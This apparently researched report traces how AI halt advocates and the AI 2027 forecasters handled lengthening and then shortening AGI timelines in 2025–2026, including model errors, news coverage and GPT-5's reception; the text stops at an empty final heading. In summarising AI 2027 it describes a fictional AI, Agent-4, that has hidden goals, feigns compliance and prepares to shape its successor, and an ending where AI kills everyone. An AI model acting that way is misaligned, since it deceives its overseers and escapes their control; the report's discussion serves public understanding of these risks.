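# How advocates of halting AI development responded to longer timeline forecasts in 2025

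## Who are the halt advocates, and what would count as a change in their position?

Some organisations and researchers want governments to stop companies from building more capable AI. They expect such systems to escape human control, and many of them think the likely result is human extinction. Their best-known argument is that these systems could arrive within years, before anyone knows how to make them safe. Two events in 2025 challenged that argument. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI overtakes human experts within a few years, moved its expected dates later. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users, and commentators began to claim that AI progress had stalled. Did the people who want a stop change what they ask for, change how they argue for it, or carry on as before?

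### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Definitions differ, and stricter ones lead to later forecasts. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, defined AGI strictly in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), as systems competitive with humanity's best at almost any task. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than the best humans at essentially all intellectual tasks.

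Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or humanity intend. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000, divides alignment into two tasks, choosing the right goal and getting that goal into the system at all. MIRI considers the second task more basic, because training shapes observable behaviour and gives developers no way to verify what the system is really pursuing. MIRI also expects superintelligence to follow quickly once AI reaches human level, so forecasts about AGI matter to its campaign about superintelligence.

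A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will arrive. Properly given, it is a probability distribution over dates, and people usually compress it into one number. The modal year is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The two can lie years apart, as in this invented forecast:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives then | Running total |
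|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Year 2 | 18% | 23% |
| Year 3 | 15% | 38% |
| Year 4 | 11% | 49% |
| Year 5 | 9% | 58% |
| Years 6–15 | 25% | 83% |
| Later or never | 17% | 100% |

Year 2 is the modal year, but the median falls in early year 5, when the running total passes 50%. The long tail of late dates makes the median later without changing the mode.

Suppose the forecaster then reads discouraging results and moves nine percentage points of probability from years 3 and 4 into years 6–15. The median moves about a year later, to early year 6, and the modal year stays the same. A journalist who compares the old modal year with the new median will report that the forecast moved four years later.

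Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median forecast to 2028 by the launch. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still the year he thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. His co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that basically all of the rest of the team also saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later complained that several newspapers had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with newer medians.

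### The in-time argument

The argument from speed has four steps:

1. Superintelligence may arrive within T years.
2. Making it safe will take A years of research.
3. A is probably larger than T.
4. So superintelligence will probably arrive before anyone can make it safe, and development must stop until the safety work has caught up.

The last step also assumes that an unsafe superintelligence would cause a catastrophe that leaves no second attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in his *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that people in other fields learn from a failed first try, but with superintelligence they would be dead.

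Advocates have given rough estimates for both T and A. For T, MIRI wrote in early 2025 that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if that were still two decades away. For A, it wrote that alignment could easily take "multiple generations of researchers". Yudkowsky noted in 2023 that more than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of that year, and he thought that solving safety could reasonably take at least half as long.

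A halt has to add enough time to close the gap between A and T. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers and found a median expectation of nine years to AGI and a mean of 14.6, with one outlier at 52. The median is about two decades short of Yudkowsky's thirty years. This is a rough estimate, since the poll was about AGI and the thirty years come from a historical comparison. A is less well grounded than T, because forecasters have models and benchmark trends for T, while MIRI's figure for A is a judgement about how hard the problem looks. Whether the case for a halt still holds with a larger T depends on how much larger A is, and on whether there are other reasons to halt.

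### From a six-month pause to an open-ended halt

The demand reached a wide public in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols requiring systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

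The institute put no date on AGI, but wrote in its FAQs that it worked on the assumption that AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected". It told readers who thought AGI was hype that AI systems were growing more powerful whatever they were called, that nobody knew the upper limit, and that malicious people could already misuse them. The signatories did not share one timeline either. They included Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long doubted that language models were close to AGI.

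The institute acknowledged that six months would not be enough to put the letter's governance measures in place, but it hoped a pause would help build the political will for them. It also defended the pause by saying that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which advocates of a much longer halt cannot say.

Yudkowsky's *Time* article, published the same month, argued that a six-month moratorium would not fix the situation. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power allowed for training, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. He also wanted them to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

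Neither demand succeeded. The Guardian (2023) reported that September that the letter had failed to secure a hiatus despite more than 30,000 signatories. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told the paper he had not expected the letter to stop the companies and blamed a "race to the bottom" among them. The institute titled its press release for the anniversary *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The original letter had also called for regulation, so the headline marked a shift of emphasis, and it came nearly two years before the release of GPT-5.

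MIRI had spent most of two decades on alignment research, but its priorities changed during 2023. In its 2024 strategy update, it announced that policy and communications would now probably take priority. Its new first objective was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity's knowledge had drastically changed and it was possible to keep the systems out of malicious or careless hands. MIRI wanted the halt to be temporary, and wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. If governments lacked the will for a moratorium, MIRI's second choice was an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

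By early 2025, the off switch had become the first step in MIRI's proposals. In *The Problem*, published on its website in February, MIRI called it the international community's top immediate priority and said it was meant to enable a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. MIRI's technical governance team built a research agenda around the same sequence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) proposed building the off switch first and using it for a global moratorium once the political will exists. The moratorium would end when the field had "justified confidence" that it could resume without catastrophic risk, which they warned might take decades. They expected superintelligence in the 2020s or 2030s, so a forecast could shift by several years and still fall within their range.

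### Who counts as a halt advocate

A halt is an enforced stop to developing more capable frontier AI until someone can show that it is safe to continue or some other condition is met. A pause is a halt presented as temporary, though campaigners also use the word for stops of unspecified length. A halt advocate is a person or organisation whose main public demand is either a halt or a ban on superintelligence.

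MIRI qualifies as a halt advocate, and so do three campaign groups: PauseAI, an international volunteer movement; Stop AI, an American group that uses civil disobedience; and ControlAI, a British group that lobbies lawmakers and runs public campaigns. The Future of Life Institute qualifies only for its work on superintelligence, since it also campaigns on autonomous weapons and present-day harms from AI.

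Several people whom the press often groups with these organisations do not fit the definition. *AI 2027* was written by forecasters. The AI Futures Project concludes from its own uncertainty that society should prepare for AGI and superintelligence in case they come soon, which is different from demanding that development stop.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, is harder to classify. He signed the 2023 letter, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, and the Future of Life Institute consulted him while writing it. But signing one letter calling for a six-month pause does not make a halt his main demand, and most of his work is on how to build AI more safely. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, has put the existential risk above 50%, but that estimate does not establish what he thinks should be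 done. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, works mainly on regulation and on how society can adapt.

Distinguishing forecasters from the campaigns matters because forecasters revise their predictions in public. If a forecaster changes a date and a newspaper treats them as a spokesman for the campaigns, readers will conclude that the campaigns have backed down.

### Telling a change from a restatement

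A position has two parts. The prescription is what an advocate asks for, and it changes if any one of four things changes: what the halt covers, what triggers it, how long it lasts or who enforces it. The rhetoric is how the advocate argues. It changes if the dates cited, the reasons stressed or the degree of urgency change. The prescriptions on record before August 2025 already differed a good deal from one another:

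| Source | What stops | Trigger | Duration | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediate | At least six months | The labs, or governments if the labs delay |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | All large training runs and computing clusters | Immediate | Indefinite | States, by agreement and if necessary by force |
| MIRI, February 2025 | Progress toward superintelligence | Off switch now, halt "sufficiently soon" | Until superintelligence can be made alignable | States, through a worldwide ban |
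| Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | Frontier development and deployment | Off switch first, halt once political will exists | Until there is justified confidence, perhaps decades | States, by international agreement |

None of these triggers is a year or a forecast, so a later forecast does not by itself alter any of the four demands, though it could lead an advocate to ask for something else. An advocate who wanted an immediate halt in 2024 and now wants one only when AI can automate its own research has changed the trigger, and therefore the prescription. Replacing "by 2027" with "within a decade" while still seeking the same treaty changes only the rhetoric.

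A change in position after August 2025 counts as a response to longer timelines only if the advocate connects the two, or if no other event explains the change equally well. This test is needed because a change can have several causes. When MIRI turned to policy in 2023, it said it had become less hopeful that technical solutions would arrive in time and that the public was more receptive than it had expected. Some of its staff had also found GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected.

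August 2025 is the dividing line because GPT-5 came out that month and Kokotajlo moved his median again. Lifland had moved his in July, so writing from the few weeks before August is harder to classify. Anything an advocate wrote earlier is evidence of their starting position rather than a response to these events. The date of writing matters more than the date of publication. MIRI reposted *The Problem* on a discussion forum in August 2025, but the text had been on MIRI's website since February, so it was not a response to GPT-5. The same caution applies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares brought out in September 2025, since authors finish a book well before it is published.

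Silence is harder to interpret, because an organisation that published nothing about timelines in autumn 2025 may have kept its view, changed it privately, or been busy with something else. An old demand still on its website is weak evidence that it kept its view, because nobody may have reviewed the page. Evidence of an unchanged position must be a dated restatement from after the forecasts were revised, preferably one that mentions the revisions. Even that would not show that all the organisation's members agree. MIRI's own strategy update included a dissent from a colleague who thought research was still MIRI's greater strength.

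## How far did the authors of AI 2027 move their dates, and why?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario about a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. The company's AI systems take over its coding and then the rest of its research, and each generation helps build a better one. OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Its staff find each model harder to supervise than the last. One model, Agent-4, has goals of its own, pretends to comply, and prepares to shape its successor (forum summary, *AI 2027 what superintelligence looks like*). In one ending, the race continues and AI kills everyone. In the other, more hopeful ending, development slows down. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation.

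Lifland told AXRP that when the team began writing, the story's timing was close to the median forecast of Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 in January 2025. He moved it to 2028 in February, mainly because a forecasting argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him. He suspected that the slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, had already shaped his intuitions. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's foreword clarifying that 2027 had only been their most likely year.

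### The dates on record

The AI 2027 authors find "AGI" too loose a term for a dated forecast. When they give a date for it, they mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company reaches an earlier milestone, Automated Coder (AC), when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The medians below come from the AI Futures Project's record of its past forecasts and from its 2026 updates.

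| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | – | – | – |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – | – | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | – | – |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
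| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AGI dates for April 2026 are approximate, because the authors wrote only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half. When a forecast names just a year, they assume the middle of that year. By that convention, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved later by about two and a half years between the scenario's publication and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

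Kokotajlo and Lifland had previously made much larger revisions toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2050 in early 2020, and Lifland's was roughly 2060 in 2021. The 2025 shift of two or three years would also close only a small part of the gap of about two decades in the in-time argument.

### Errors in the first model

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) supplied the scenario's quantitative forecast in *Timelines Forecast*. They forecast when AI would reach the superhuman coder (SC) milestone, which is similar to an Automated Coder but somewhat more demanding. One version of their model used time horizons measured by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete such tasks at a stated success rate. For example, a model with an 80% horizon of one hour completes four in five tasks that take a skilled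 person an hour. Horizons had been growing exponentially, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when they would be long enough for an AI to replace human coders.

The two versions of the model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder (SC). Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected the framework was missing something. In May 2025 he made some corrections in response to feedback, which lengthened his timelines noticeably but not greatly.

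The best-known criticism came in June, when a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Much of it concerned the assumption that horizons might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the time needed for all later doublings adds up to a finite sum:

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + 0.729D + … = 10D

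If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after fifty months, whether today's models can handle tasks of one minute or one day. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on the measured abilities of current models. titotal argued that AI 2027 gave too little justification for this shape, and found places where the code did not match the written description.

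AI 2027 assumed superexponential growth in AI's time horizon, and its authors kept that assumption in their later work. They reason that if AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, which an exponential curve never does. But this doesn't show when growth becomes superexponential, and the forecast depends on that timing. In December 2025 Kokotajlo reported that switching to plain exponential growth delayed his Automated Coder date by five years, to 2034, a larger shift than everything he learned in 2025 had caused. With exponential growth and the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, the date was 2030.

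In July, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing "corrections to our timelines model" and "downlift". He did not name titotal in that note, so it is uncertain how much of the change came from the critique. He did not explain "downlift" either, but forecasters use "uplift" for the speed-up that AI gives to human workers, so the word suggests AI slowing them down. He probably had in mind a randomised trial METR published that month, in which experienced open-source developers took about 19% longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. The trial would have mattered to his forecast because the model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research and that this effect would grow.

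### The model of December 2025

The largest revision came on 30 December with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first runs from the present to an Automated Coder. The forecast for this stage still relies mainly on the trend in METR's time horizons, adjusted for growth in computing power and staff and for the help that AI gives to research. The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which also matches the best human researchers at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the third, AI research no longer needs humans, and systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence. Only some of the model's parameters are based on data, and the rest are guesses.

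They compared the new model with the old one by setting every parameter to Lifland's median estimate. The old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if horizons grew superexponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new one gave December 2031. The delay was therefore between three and a quarter and five years, and the authors broke down the larger figure:

| Change to the model | Delay to the superhuman coder |
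|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | About 2 years |
| Revised parameters, mostly for the growth of time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments counted as an input to research | About 1 year |

Two faults in the old model account for the first row. One was that it did not allow for diminishing returns. If AI doubled the amount of research a company could do, the model assumed that the company's software would improve twice as fast for as long as the doubling lasted. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the same effort produces less progress as time goes on. The authors wrote that they had not realised they were assuming no such slowdown.

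The other fault was that the old model overestimated how much AI speeds up research before it can replace human coders. The model measured progress toward that milestone in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It assumed that an AI halfway to the milestone on this measure would also be halfway to the full speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a superhuman coder would make research nine times as fast, the halfway system would already make it three times as fast. The new model has much smaller early gains. A bug in the code caused about half of this difference, and an optimistic method of filling in the intermediate values caused the rest. Both faults compounded, because research that is too fast one year brings forward the systems that speed it up the next.

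This breakdown supports the authors' claim that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. Only 0.6 of the five years came directly from a disappointing measurement, the slower growth of 80% time horizons, and even that figure leaves out Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that had done well at the 50% success rate. Counting all the revised parameters as new evidence, along with the lower projections for computing power and staff, would still explain only two of the five years. The other three came from mistakes and omissions that the authors could have corrected in April 2025 without waiting to see how AI progressed.

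The calculation uses Lifland's parameters, though, and fits his revisions better than Kokotajlo's. Lifland moved to 2035 in November after seeing the new model's intermediate results. Kokotajlo had already moved to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In November he gave "around 2030" and wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. His impression of actual AI progress therefore played a larger part in his revisions.

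By December he still found it hard to believe that an Automated Coder was more than five years away, but he followed the model because he thought it more likely that his intuitions were wrong. He also expected progress on benchmarks to slow down in the next year or two. AI companies had recently gained a lot by scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and he doubted that they could keep increasing it at the same rate. But he also mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat shorter timelines, and he thought his next revision would probably bring the dates forward.

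### The news reports of January 2026

The scenario had become famous enough for its revision to make the news. The Guardian headlined its article "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and other outlets followed. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* repeated the Guardian's account, putting fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027 and giving 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. A reader who compared 2034 with the year in the scenario's title would conclude that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction by seven years.

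That comparison mixes different quantities. The scenario's date was a modal year, while 2034 was the new model's output with median parameters. The AI Futures Project named the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror among the outlets that had made this mistake. These outlets had also taken the default display on the project's website for Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's parameters. Lifland himself adjusts the model's output for things it leaves out, and his date for an Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's.

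The reports also used 2034 for superintelligence, a later milestone than AGI. Kokotajlo's median for AGI that month was December 2030. The AGI forecast had therefore moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, about a third of the apparent delay.

The authors also objected to the suggestion that they had ever been confident about 2027. They had stressed their uncertainty in the original scenario, and their note in the foreword predated the new model by more than a month. The Guardian's story, as Antena 3 relayed it, did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected later dates. The authors accepted some of the blame because they had not reported their old medians or their new modal year very prominently. They changed the website to show results from Kokotajlo's parameters by default.

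### The dates move forward again

The longer forecasts did not last. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the first months of the scenario with actual events. They estimated that progress on their quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029, but they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it.

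On 2 April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) shortened both men's forecasts. Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. There were four main reasons. They switched to METR's revised set of tasks, on which horizons grew faster. They added results from newly evaluated models, including Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Their estimates of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

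Kokotajlo's lower requirement reflects his judgement about what coding involves, not a measurement of AI progress. Lowering it from a three-year to a one-year horizon removes about 1.6 doublings, which saves roughly six months on a plain exponential trend with a four-month doubling time. This is a substantial part of his revision, but Lifland's date moved by a similar amount and the announcement lists no such change for him, so the faster measured trend was enough to move his date.

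The forecasters had other evidence too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies who had predicted that AI research would soon be automated were still making that prediction, both publicly and privately. Summing up the update, Kokotajlo wrote that coding progress over the previous three to five months had beaten the forecasters' expectations. Evidence played a larger part in bringing the dates forward in April than in pushing them back in December.

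In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The method assumes that the excess of this factor over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers at AI companies were working at twice their unaided speed, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

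The result depends on an uncertain starting point. In an April 2026 Anthropic survey, employees reported an average uplift of 4, though they may well have overestimated it. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the true uplift in August was 1.2 and Kokotajlo's other estimates were right, the same calculation gives about May 2029, a year later.

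A third method used AI companies' revenue. The three authors found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to similar dates, though they had chosen the parameters for each method themselves. Kokotajlo's overall median for an Automated Coder was now November 2027, their colleague Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. The forecasts assumed development at the fastest technically feasible pace, so a government-enforced halt would delay the milestone without proving them wrong.

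### The November 2026 forecast

A much sharper revision followed on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments slowed development substantially. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI blogger Zvi quoted Lifland as saying that his previous median for that milestone had been about 2030.

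The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the central numbers. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined index of test scores, and from October 2025 they gained about 29, or about 1.9 times the earlier pace. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which agrees with the forecasters' estimate that AI had raised progress to 1.7 times its historical rate.

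In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The forecasters kept only the simulations in which it had happened and found a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They calculated that the acceleration was five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario they had spent a year describing as too fast.

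They also wrote that if a Superhuman AI Researcher was coming in 2027, it was extremely urgent to pause frontier development or slow it substantially, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In their January clarification, they had called only for society to be prepared. The group had already set out a plan for such an agreement in *AI 2040*, a second scenario that it published before the August update.

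METR's figures are very uncertain. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the acceleration could be anywhere from 1.1 times, which would be almost no change, to 2.9 times, according to 凤凰网. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host, said in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR had ruled out extra computing power as the source of the speed-up. METR thought that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the number that matters most to the new forecast.

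The forecasters wrote their update quickly and warned that it might contain errors, but thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusions. They could not determine why their earlier model had been so far off. Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought much of the update should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at publicly released models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

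The technology writer Ramez Naam disputed the basis of these forecasts the same month. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argued that test scores exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary research, because test designers choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Data from inside OpenAI and Google showed AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's real-world time horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. METR's estimate came from Anthropic alone, and mostly from tests with clear goals and checkable results. Both findings could be accurate if AI is improving quickly at such tasks but slowly at the rest of a researcher's job. In that case, the November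 dates are probably too early.

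## How did GPT-5's reception become a case against warnings of imminent AGI?

GPT-5 reached far more people in 2025 than the revisions to *AI 2027*, which had a fairly small audience. OpenAI released it on 7 August, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Within two weeks, users had revolted, newspapers were asking whether AI had hit a wall, and a White House adviser had said the "doomers" were wrong.

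### Why the launch disappointed people

GPT-5's name alone raised expectations. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford recalled that GPT-2 was the first language model to write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 was the first that was really useful, and GPT-4 was good enough to ace a bar exam. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised expectations further by saying that the new model had scared him and that using it was like having a PhD adviser on any topic, as the journalist Garrison Lovely recounted in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*.

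GPT-5 was several models under one name, and a program called a router chose which one answered each question. The router malfunctioned at launch. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), complained that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. On one index of test scores, GPT-5 ranked first at its highest setting and below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest, so two people could try it on the same day and form opposite views of how far AI had come.

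OpenAI also withdrew its older models without warning. Some users lost a tool they relied on for work, and others missed the personality of GPT-4o, an earlier model. Platformer reported that a Reddit post calling the change a bait-and-switch received 10,000 upvotes. By Sunday, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back and admitted that the sudden withdrawal was a mistake. The anger was about a product decision and had little bearing on how fast AI was improving.

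The complaint about ability was more relevant. GPT-5 was only a little better than o3, which OpenAI had released in April. Many people had gone straight from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and remembered a big improvement. Since then OpenAI and its competitors had released many intermediate models, so users had already seen most of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Altman also said that OpenAI could have built another giant model but lacked the computing power to serve many of the people who would want to use it, so it had tried to make a good model that was cheap to run.

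### The "doomer" argument

Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprinted the post with an endorsement from the economist Tyler Cowen. Sacks said the doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening, since the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He wrote that such overtaking "shouldn't be possible" if one company achieves rapid take-off. He added that AI still could not set its own objectives and needed people to prompt it and check its output.

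Sacks hedged in his post, praising the leading companies' progress and writing that the situation could change. The summary in Lichtenberg (2025), *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, omits most of this caution and presents the post as concluding that humanity remains in control.

In the weeks after the launch, Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, went further, calling the notion of imminent AGI a distraction, harmful, and "now effectively proven wrong". Gary Marcus wrote in a New York Times essay that AGI by 2027 now seemed remote. The headline described the fever dream of imminent superintelligence as finally breaking, but Marcus himself estimated that AGI was about eight to fifteen years away. Even that estimate falls within the two decades that MIRI had allowed for in February.

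### What GPT-5 could show

These statements combine three claims: no company is running away with the lead, AI is not rapidly improving itself, and AGI is not near.

Sacks was right that no company had a runaway lead among publicly available models. But the people who feared such a lead expected it only after AI had taken over much of AI research, which happens in 2027 in Kokotajlo's scenario. Both sides would predict close competition until then. Public models are also an imperfect guide, since a company with an exceptional research model has good reason to keep it from competitors. And the in-time argument for a halt doesn't depend on one company leading, because five companies approaching superintelligence together would each face the same unsolved alignment problem.

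GPT-5 is even weaker evidence about self-improvement, which was also supposed to begin only at that stage, and GPT-5 was nowhere near it. METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed developers down, is better evidence about mid-2025. But METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes that result as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. The result suggests that AI was not yet accelerating software research, but not whether it would do so later.

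GPT-5 could provide evidence about the third claim, on when AGI would arrive. Anyone who expected AGI in 2027 should have expected very capable models by August 2025, so a weak GPT-5 would have been evidence against that date. Krishnan's conclusion was reasonable if by "imminent" he meant within a year, but a single model that OpenAI had designed to be cheap could not have proved that AGI was more than ten years away.

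### The replies

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger quoted in the previous section, compared the launch with the panic over r1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, he argued that people had overrated r1 because of a misleading story about its cost, a pleasant app and lucky timing, and that they were now underrating GPT-5 for similar reasons. Many critics, he said, had tried the fast default version instead of the "Thinking" version, assumed that OpenAI had used far more computing power than it had, and given GPT-5 no credit for gains that o1 and o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, had already delivered. Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the release and that progress might still stall before AGI, but he rejected the idea that anyone now knew AGI was not coming soon.

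*GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, from the newsletter Transformer, made a similar case and blamed the model's name. It argued that OpenAI had taught people to expect a much bigger model with each new number, then used the name "GPT-5" for a refinement. OpenAI might have avoided the bad headlines if it had called o3 "GPT-5".

New Scientist had reported that, on many benchmarks, GPT-5 improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When Lovely asked which benchmarks, the article's writer named two. On a test of general knowledge, scores had risen from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4, then by only a few points with GPT-5. On a coding test, they had risen from zero to 67% and then to 93.4%. A model that already scores 86% cannot gain another 42 points, so neither test could have shown a second gain as large as the first. On a harder coding test, SWE-bench Verified, a late-2023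 version of GPT-4 had solved 2.8% of the problems, and GPT-5 solved 65%.

The critics disagreed about how much damage the slowdown narrative did. Transformer warned that it could give officials a false sense of security. Lovely pointed out that shortly after Sacks's post, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 AI chips to China. Mowshowitz also expected bad decisions if Washington stopped believing in AGI, but he thought the administration had chosen its course months earlier and was using GPT-5 as its latest talking point. The chronology supports him, since Sacks had been describing AI as a contest for market share well before August.

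### GPT-5 against the trend

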